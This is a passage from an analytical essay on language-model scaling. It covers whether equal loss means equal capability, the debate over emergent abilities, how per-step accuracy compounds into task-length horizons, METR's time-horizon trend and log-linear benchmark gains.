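Lourie and colleagues state the idea more strongly in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments: with the training data fixed, models with equal loss have similar capabilities, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. They rely mainly on the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but they also checked two transformer designs on several easy tests and found that both followed the same trend. The evidence is narrower than the claim. The models in their check were tiny, and Mayilvahanan's team measured loss on correct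 answers, which leaves out the wrong options that make accuracy hard to predict. In fact, one of their Mamba models never beat guessing on ARC Challenge, though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. (Whether frontier models with equal loss are equally capable is a harder question, since companies change their data and methods between models.)

Pretraining loss does not fully determine how well a network performs on other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They trained networks to fill in missing words until their losses were almost at that minimum. They tested whether a simple classifier could use each network's internal activity to identify hidden features of the text, such as its grammatical structure. On three artificial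 datasets, larger networks improved the results by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% at almost the same pretraining loss.

The training method also mattered. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained two networks of the same size, one normally and one with an added objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206 nats, but their accuracies on one task were 49.2% and 42.3%. A lookup table containing the exact probabilities of the missing words had the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats, but scored only 39.7%. Predicting the missing words as well as possible was evidently not enough to make the underlying structure easy to use.

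Their explanation is that many settings of a network's parameters give the same loss, and training drifts toward "flat" ones, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter settings were also more useful for other tasks. A larger network has more possible settings, and training can reach flatter ones.

These results conflict less with the fixed-data finding than they appear to, because the artificial models were within about 0.01 nats of the minimum possible loss, while Chinchilla is still about 0.16 nats above its own minimum by the corrected Chinchilla formula. Liu's team expected the effect to be strongest near the minimum, but could not test models that close to it on real text because doing so would have taken too much computation. If the effect carries over to language, larger networks would keep becoming more useful after their loss had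 almost stopped falling, so loss would increasingly understate the benefit of size as models approached the minimum.

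## Do new abilities appear suddenly as networks grow?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Results like these led some researchers to conclude that networks acquire certain abilities suddenly at a certain size. If so, a company could keep enlarging its networks without getting better at some task, then succeed with the next one it builds. Other researchers think the ability grows steadily and the scoring makes it look sudden. Scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

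### The claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of score against size, the line runs flat at the level of guessing and then climbs well above it. Extending the flat part would not have predicted the climb. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Task | Model family | Parameters when scores left chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
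|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at larger sizes, as it did on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, also did no better than chance at 62 billion parameters but beat it at 540 billion.

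The sizes in the table depend on the model as well as the task. LaMDA, another Google model, needed 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. Wei and colleagues expected better training text to lower such thresholds, and it soon did. A 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's LLaMA family beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more text and better filtering.

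### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how steady improvement can look sudden. If a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is L, it gives each token a probability of p = e^(−L). Suppose the answer has n tokens, a single wrong one makes it wrong, and errors are independent. Then

probability of a correct answer = pⁿ = e^(−nL).

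For a 20-token answer this gives:

| Probability of each token (p) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 81.8% |

The first three steps each remove one wrong token per answer, but they raise the success rate by about 3, 8 and 24 percentage points. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions, so it appears to lack an ability it has in a weak form.

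Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of exactly correct answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. With many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than chance would predict.

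They then surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed examples. Jumps appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. Two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other requires the model to give the correct option the highest probability. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, which makes it less likely that the 92% share simply reflects how many tasks used those two methods.

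Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognized handwritten characters improved smoothly on single characters but abruptly when they had to get several right at once. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models, and the researchers say explicitly that real emergent abilities may exist.

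More recent models show the same effect. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) tested a group of them on problems with multi-part answers. The score that counted only exact answers stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly.

But scoring doesn't seem to explain all of the jump in three-digit addition. By the formula above, the negative logarithm of the success rate is nL, which falls from 2.53 at 13 billion parameters to 0.22 at 175 billion. Whatever the answer's length, the loss on its tokens must therefore have fallen by a factor of 11 while size grew by a factor of 13. That implies a scaling exponent of about 0.9, compared with the 0.34 that DeepMind measured for ordinary text. With an exponent of 0.34, the larger model would have answered about 35% of the sums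 correctly instead of 80%. The calculation is rough because errors are not really independent, but it suggests that arithmetic improved unusually fast with size, even if it improved smoothly.

### Does a smooth cause make the jump unimportant?

People usually want the whole answer to be right. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would help little. Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong tokens can also be a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

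Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach one meter. Someone who could measure the jumps could predict the success. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows how to break the work into steps and measure each one, especially before any model has done the task. So a developer can predict a new model's loss accurately without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

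Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be valuable if it could predict the jump, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3 has since shown that such a prediction can work on at least one multiple-choice test. The forecast relied on other models whose accuracy was already above chance, so it doesn't show how to predict a jump using only models that score at chance.

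Some jumps also remain under scoring that gives partial credit. When Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, it fell as models grew, even among models too small to score above chance. But on one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss turned sharply downward at a certain model size.

### Thresholds in the loss

If size matters mainly because it lowers the loss, any threshold should appear at a particular loss rather than a particular size. Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for such thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave each one twelve tests at many points during training.

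On eight tests, including trivia and commonsense questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and grade-school math problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Model size did not visibly affect the relation between loss and score, so a small network that reached 2.2 by training on more text began to improve at the same loss as a large one.

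A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size when the amount of text is fixed. If the loss is E + a·N^(−α) and an ability appears below a loss of η, the network needs

N > (a/(η − E))^(1/α).

The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer.

Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, added up over the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at picking the correct option. With four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average score of 1.5. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the correct answer.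 Schaeffer's team had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, so part of the smooth improvement they saw may have come from small models becoming less overconfident.

This is better evidence for real thresholds than a graph of exact scores, but it has gaps. Du's team did not try continuous scores on the math problems, where a model has to get several steps right and the pⁿ effect could keep small models' scores near zero. On MMLU, part of the threshold may come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all, but that can't explain all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du's team suspects that MMLU's threshold comes from its harder questions.

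### Luck in training

Most scaling studies train only one network of each size, so a chance difference between two networks can look like a sudden new ability. Whether a network learns a skill can depend on its random seed, which sets its starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training text. If 30% of networks of one size learn a skill and 70% of networks of the next size do, a researcher who trains one of each has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and might report a jump. The average over many networks would show a steady rise from 30% to 70%.

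*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real networks. The researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the exact score with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the scoring method did not cause the split.

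There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were. But some networks succeeded well below the size at which most did, so the jump in a typical scaling graph would have overstated the minimum.

In a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took two models from the open Qwen2.5 family, reset their last layers to random values and trained them further on news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored almost zero, because they failed to answer in the required format, and a group that scored 25% or more. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around chance or better. The experiment mostly measures how reliably a model relearns an answer format, which is a modest ability.

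In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked skills through ordinary pretraining, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from the Pythia family, between 14 and 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest networks never learned it, but all ten networks did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Each network that learned the task did so abruptly, at a point in training that varied with the random seed and came earlier on average in larger networks.

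The team also found a likely cause. A transformer contains attention heads, components that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Just as a network learned the sequence task, some of its heads switched from drawing on all tokens about equally to drawing on the few that mattered. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the same network saved just before the jump, the earlier version immediately gained most of the skill. The 2026 book *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives changes of scoring, questions and prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Baherwani's team found one, but each of their main tests used a single prompt, and the skills were very simple.

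Repeating a frontier training run dozens of times would cost too much, so we don't know how much luck affects the results at that scale. In these experiments, larger networks learned most skills more reliably. A graph based on one network per size would miss that improvement if both the smaller and larger networks failed, and exaggerate it if only the larger one happened to succeed.

### Jumps in small networks

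In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a jump in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and trained networks of 14 to 410 million parameters. Networks below a certain size memorized almost none of the biographies, but above that size accuracy quickly passed 60%. The critical size was larger when biographies made up less of the text. More training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a network with 70 million parameters still memorized almost none of them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

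Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the total loss most. In a simplified version, let r be the share of biographies, v the reduction in loss on biographies from each unit of capacity, and a·M^(−α) the reducible loss on web text at capacity M. Memorizing biographies becomes worthwhile when

r·v > (1 − r)·α·a·M^(−α−1).

The left side is constant, while the right side shrinks as the network grows. All the capacity goes to web text until the network reaches the critical size, after which extra capacity goes to the biographies. Diminishing returns on common text can therefore cause a sudden gain in rarer knowledge.

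The biographies are artificial, and the size comparison used networks far smaller than current models. Still, the team found a similar jump for a math task, and networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed thresholds when the share of biographies changed. Networks also remembered much more when the same share of text covered fewer people, so each fact appeared more often. The critical size therefore depends partly on how developers prepare the data.

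Much weaker evidence comes from Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a network of 3.6 million parameters on about a million characters of Shakespeare, using five seeds. Late in the first half of training, the average length of the correctly spelled words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, with no matching change in the loss. Hong and Hong call this a phase transition. But they trained only one size of network, so the result concerns change during training rather than with network size. They also counted a word as correct only if all its characters were right, and this kind of scoring can make steady progress look sudden.

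The largest comparison found no sharp jumps. Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarize, analyzed public scores for 1,186 models on six tests and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. On all twelve tests, average performance changed gradually with size, and sometimes fell. However, these models came from many developers who used different training text and methods. If each family of models jumps at a different size, averaging across families would hide the jumps.

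### What thresholds mean for returns to size

If abilities have thresholds, returns to size are uneven, though they can still shrink overall. A network may score no better on a test after a tenfold increase in size, then much better after the next one, as happened on the Word in Context test.

This example again uses an invented family of networks whose reducible loss is 1 nat at a billion parameters and falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in size. It assumes that new abilities appear each time the loss falls by another 0.1 nats. The last column shows how many would have to appear at each threshold to keep the number of new abilities per added parameter the same as in the first step.

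| Reducible loss at the threshold | Parameters needed | Parameters added | New abilities needed for constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 billion | | |
| 0.7 | 40 billion | 30 billion | 1 |
| 0.6 | 195 billion | 155 billion | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 trillion | 1.08 trillion | 36 |

If only one ability appeared at each threshold, returns would shrink quickly even though every ability arrived suddenly. Returns would increase only if the number of abilities grew faster than the values in the last column. Returns are constant in the quantization model, where the number of skills grows in proportion to size. We can't tell which case is right from studies of emergence, since they cover a few tasks at a time, often chosen because they showed a jump. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

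For the same reason, a score stuck at chance is weak evidence of how a larger network would perform. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at chance, and considered them good candidates for future emergence. An all-or-nothing score can be the same for a task that the next network will solve and one that no larger network will. The loss on the correct answers sometimes distinguishes the two, because it can start to fall well before the score improves.

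## Do small gains in reliability compound on long tasks?

A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right look almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second should last about ten times as many steps before its first mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. The arithmetic is correct, and larger models did last longer in their experiment. But if errors fall only as fast as the reducible loss, the length of task a network can complete still grows much more slowly than the network does. The best-known record of AI systems completing longer tasks can't show how task length grows with network size, because it tracks release dates instead.

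### From step accuracy to horizon length

If a model completes each step of a task with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing H steps is p^H, by the same rule that can make multi-digit arithmetic appear suddenly. The horizon length is the value of H at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Step accuracy (p) | Horizon at 50% success (steps) | Horizon at 80% success (steps) |
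|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is close to ln 2/(1 − p), where p is the per-step accuracy, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A tiny rise in p lengthens the horizon by about ln 2/(1 − p)² times that rise, so the same rise adds 100 times as many steps at 99.9% accuracy as at 99%.

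People have more often used this arithmetic to argue against language models. Sinha and colleagues take their assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If errors accumulate, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain one for any fixed p below 1, but the length at which this becomes a problem depends heavily on p.

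The formula also shows how steady growth in the horizon can look like stagnation when measured by step accuracy. Doubling the horizon requires raising step accuracy from p to √p, because (√p)^(2H) = p^H. If accuracy starts at 99%, four successive doublings raise it to 99.50%, 99.75%, 99.87% and 99.94%. The horizon grows from 69 steps to about 1,100, while the gains in accuracy shrink from half a percentage point to a sixteenth of one.

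### What compounding does for returns to size

To relate the horizon to the number of parameters, N, we need to know how fast the error rate falls as networks grow. Fogelson and colleagues argued that on tasks with many steps, the error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss once errors are rare. If so, and if DeepMind's exponent of 0.34 applies, the horizon grows as N^0.34. The next table starts from a hypothetical network with a billion parameters and a step accuracy of 99%.

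| Parameters | Step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | Steps gained | Steps gained per extra billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99.00% | 69 | | |
| 10 billion | 99.54% | 151 | 82 | 9.1 |
| 100 billion | 99.79% | 331 | 180 | 2.0 |
| 1 trillion | 99.90% | 725 | 394 | 0.44 |

Each tenfold increase in model size adds less accuracy than the last, but it adds more to the number of steps a model can complete. Accuracy scores therefore understate the improvement on long tasks. Yet each added parameter still adds fewer steps than the one before, so returns per parameter diminish even after compounding. Under the same assumptions, doubling the number of steps requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute according to the published Chinchilla constants.

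Returns per parameter would be constant only if the error rate were inversely proportional to model size, which means an exponent of 1. GPT-3's results on three-digit sums implied an exponent of about 0.9, so errors on some skills may fall nearly that fast. For most skills, nobody has measured the exponent.

Sinha and colleagues prefer the horizon, the length of task a model can finish, to step accuracy because employers often pay people for their time, so the horizon may better track a model's economic value. This is a reasonable argument about value, but as a measure of intelligence, the horizon has the same problem with units as loss. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds this problem in every existing measure of AI capability.

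### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models do better on long tasks when length is the main difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model needed almost no planning or outside knowledge, because the researchers supplied both the sequence of words and the dictionary.

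The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its 100 trials. By the formula, its average step accuracy was at most about 95%. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to make a mistake in half its trials.

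Larger models lasted considerably longer in both families. The researchers write that the improvements "do not seem diminishing", but they declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family. That was sensible, since so few points could hardly show whether the horizon grows in proportion to size or more slowly. The result does show that testing only the first step would have missed most of the difference between a medium-sized model and a large one.

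The task required no extra knowledge, so knowledge can't explain why the larger models did better. They may have done better because a larger network contains several circuits that do the same job and average out one another's errors. Sinha and colleagues roughly imitated this by sampling many answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model and taking the most common one, which helped only slightly. When they tested the two operations separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of them, so the errors came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

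(Answers in the wrong format also counted as mistakes. They made up about a tenth of samples for most models, but more for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which tended to write out the whole sum where only the total belonged.)

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the task went on. The record of earlier turns was growing longer and contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

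Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it results from pretraining, because a model that has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

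Larger models largely overcame the problem of length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still made more mistakes when it contained errors.

Thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did fix self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that had learned to think through reinforcement learning were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The training may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern, or perhaps they approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't think, which gives the second explanation some support. But deletion wouldn't help on a task that depends on something from fifty turns ago. Telling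 models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

Self-conditioning probably also matters outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on AI agents' failed attempts at three more realistic tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks questions that require research, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. These figures are rough because deciding which step went wrong is often a matter of opinion.

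Larger models still lasted longer even when they used thinking and each turn contained ten words instead of one. This was true of both the thinking Qwen3 models and the Gemma3 models, which the researchers prompted to reason step by step.

In a second test, the researchers gave leading 2025 models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. These models are now out of date, but the spread of their results illustrates compounding well. The last column gives the step accuracy each result implies if errors are independent.

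| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The longest list is 18 times the shortest, yet the implied accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

### METR's time horizons

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, not the AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the first version of this measurement to March 2025, and the next version kept the method but used more tasks.

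Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the 228 software tasks in that later version. METR had software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI then attempted the tasks several times on its own, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR originally fitted a curve to each AI's results,

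ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − b·log₂(t),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are constants for that AI. The two sides are zero when P is one half, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b). For GPT-4 it comes to about 4 minutes.

According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

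The speed of this trend is better established than the length of any one horizon. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Partly for this reason, its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had overestimated every human time by half, for example, all the horizons would be too long by the same proportion, and the doubling time would not change. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could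 make the doubling time wrong too.

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Nobody knows whether difficulty will rise with length at the usual rate for tasks that take people weeks.

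### Do real tasks behave like chains of steps?

METR's data suggest that a model near its horizon often succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt. If failure came from bad luck at some step, the results would be mixed. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by one AI at one task. If the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% horizon therefore seems to mean partly that a model can reliably do about half the tasks of that length, rather than that it has an even chance at each. A longer horizon may then come from learning new kinds of task as well as from making fewer slips.

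Models can also correct their mistakes, so the simple formula underestimates the length of task they can complete. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 693. Better checking can lengthen the horizon as much as better first attempts. The running-sum experiment could not show this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a task as failed after any error, even if the model later fixed it. Self-correction is easier in programming, where a failed test exposes the mistake, than in work without such a check.

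Other tasks depend on an idea that a model either has or lacks. If q is the chance of finding the idea and the rest of the task is a chain of n steps, the chance of success is q·p^n, and the horizon becomes

H = ln(s/q)/ln(p).

At a step accuracy of 99.9%, the 50% horizon is 693 steps if q is 1, 470 if q is 0.8, and 182 if q is 0.6. If q is below one half, no improvement in p can bring the success rate up to 50%. A larger model could then reach 50% only if it were better at finding the idea.

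METR's newer tasks give some evidence that this distinction matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, and cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to other work.

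*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), estimates that METR's method would give OpenAI's models an 80% horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and Google's models one 41 times longer than Google found. METR had not measured these horizons directly, so Naam extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted to many benchmarks. The comparison is also very sensitive to requests that no model could have fulfilled. If 15% of requests were impossible or too vague, q could be at most 0.85, and the formula would cut the 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length. At 20%, the horizon would fall to zero. Impossible requests might therefore explain some of the gap, but Naam is probably right that performance on tidy, checkable tasks overstates what models can do with messier ones.

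### How much of METR's trend could come from size?

METR plots horizons against model release dates. Newer models often differ from older ones in training text, post-training and software tools as well as in size, so a doubling time of 3.6 months does not measure how horizons grow with parameters, or even with compute.

A rough calculation suggests that lower pretraining loss cannot explain the trend through compounding alone. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If step errors fell only in proportion to the reducible loss, the horizon would grow as compute to the power of 0.154, based on the published Chinchilla exponents. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the rate Ord cites, the horizon would grow by only about 47% a year. Either errors on METR's tasks fall much faster than the reducible loss, or most of the growth has other causes.

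The second test by Sinha and colleagues gives a clear example of another cause. Neither DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with over a trillion, could reliably add up more than six numbers when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100.

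## Do benchmark scores rise in step with the logarithm of compute?

Among models that share a training recipe, broad measures of ability rise by roughly equal amounts each time training compute grows tenfold. The score on any single test rises at this steady rate only through the middle of its range. Needing ten times the compute for each equal gain is a poor return per operation, but the same gain looks quite different in other units, such as the odds of winning a game. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that the economic value of intelligence grows fast enough to justify the expense, but there is much less evidence for this than for the trend in scores.

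### Two readings of a straight line

Suppose a score S follows

S = 50 + 5·log₁₀(C/10²²),

which is a log-linear gain of five points for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Gain | Gain per extra 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 50 | | |
| 10²³ | 55 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 5 | 0.056 |
| 10²⁵ | 65 | 5 | 0.0056 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same five points, but the gain per added operation is ten times smaller at each step. Which of these matters more depends on how compute grows. A developer whose compute quadruples every year gains three points a year for as long as the linear trend holds. A developer who can add only 10²² operations a year needs nine years for the first five points and ninety for the next five.

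### Fits across families of models

A single developer rarely releases enough sizes of one model to test this relationship, so researchers have pooled models from many developers. Owen (2024) fitted curves relating benchmark scores to compute across such a pool. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which a single pooled curve ignores.

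Ruan's team let each family have its own line. They collected standard test scores for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and they treated it as a measure of general capability. Within each family it followed

capability ≈ θ·log C + ν,

where θ and ν are constants for that family. The lines fitted well, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). The approach also worked for prediction: from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of acting as an agent. But families typically contain only three to five sizes, and a straight line through so few points can easily hide a gentle bend.

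Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves to the best scores that post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute, then tested whether curves fitted to models from one period held for models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that scored above the old curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same compute produced higher scores than before. Zhang's team also combined the six tests into a few general factors, much as Ruan's team had, and only the first factor rose clearly with compute.

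### Why a single benchmark flattens

A benchmark score plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-curve, like the curves that relate loss to accuracy. It is nearly straight around its midpoint and nearly flat at both ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both ends. OpenAI's GPT-1 and the more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

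On the hard mathematics test in Zhang's data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose very quickly, from 3% in the earliest data to 94% in the latest. A much larger model could then score at most six points higher, even if it was much better at mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the estimate for the same size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

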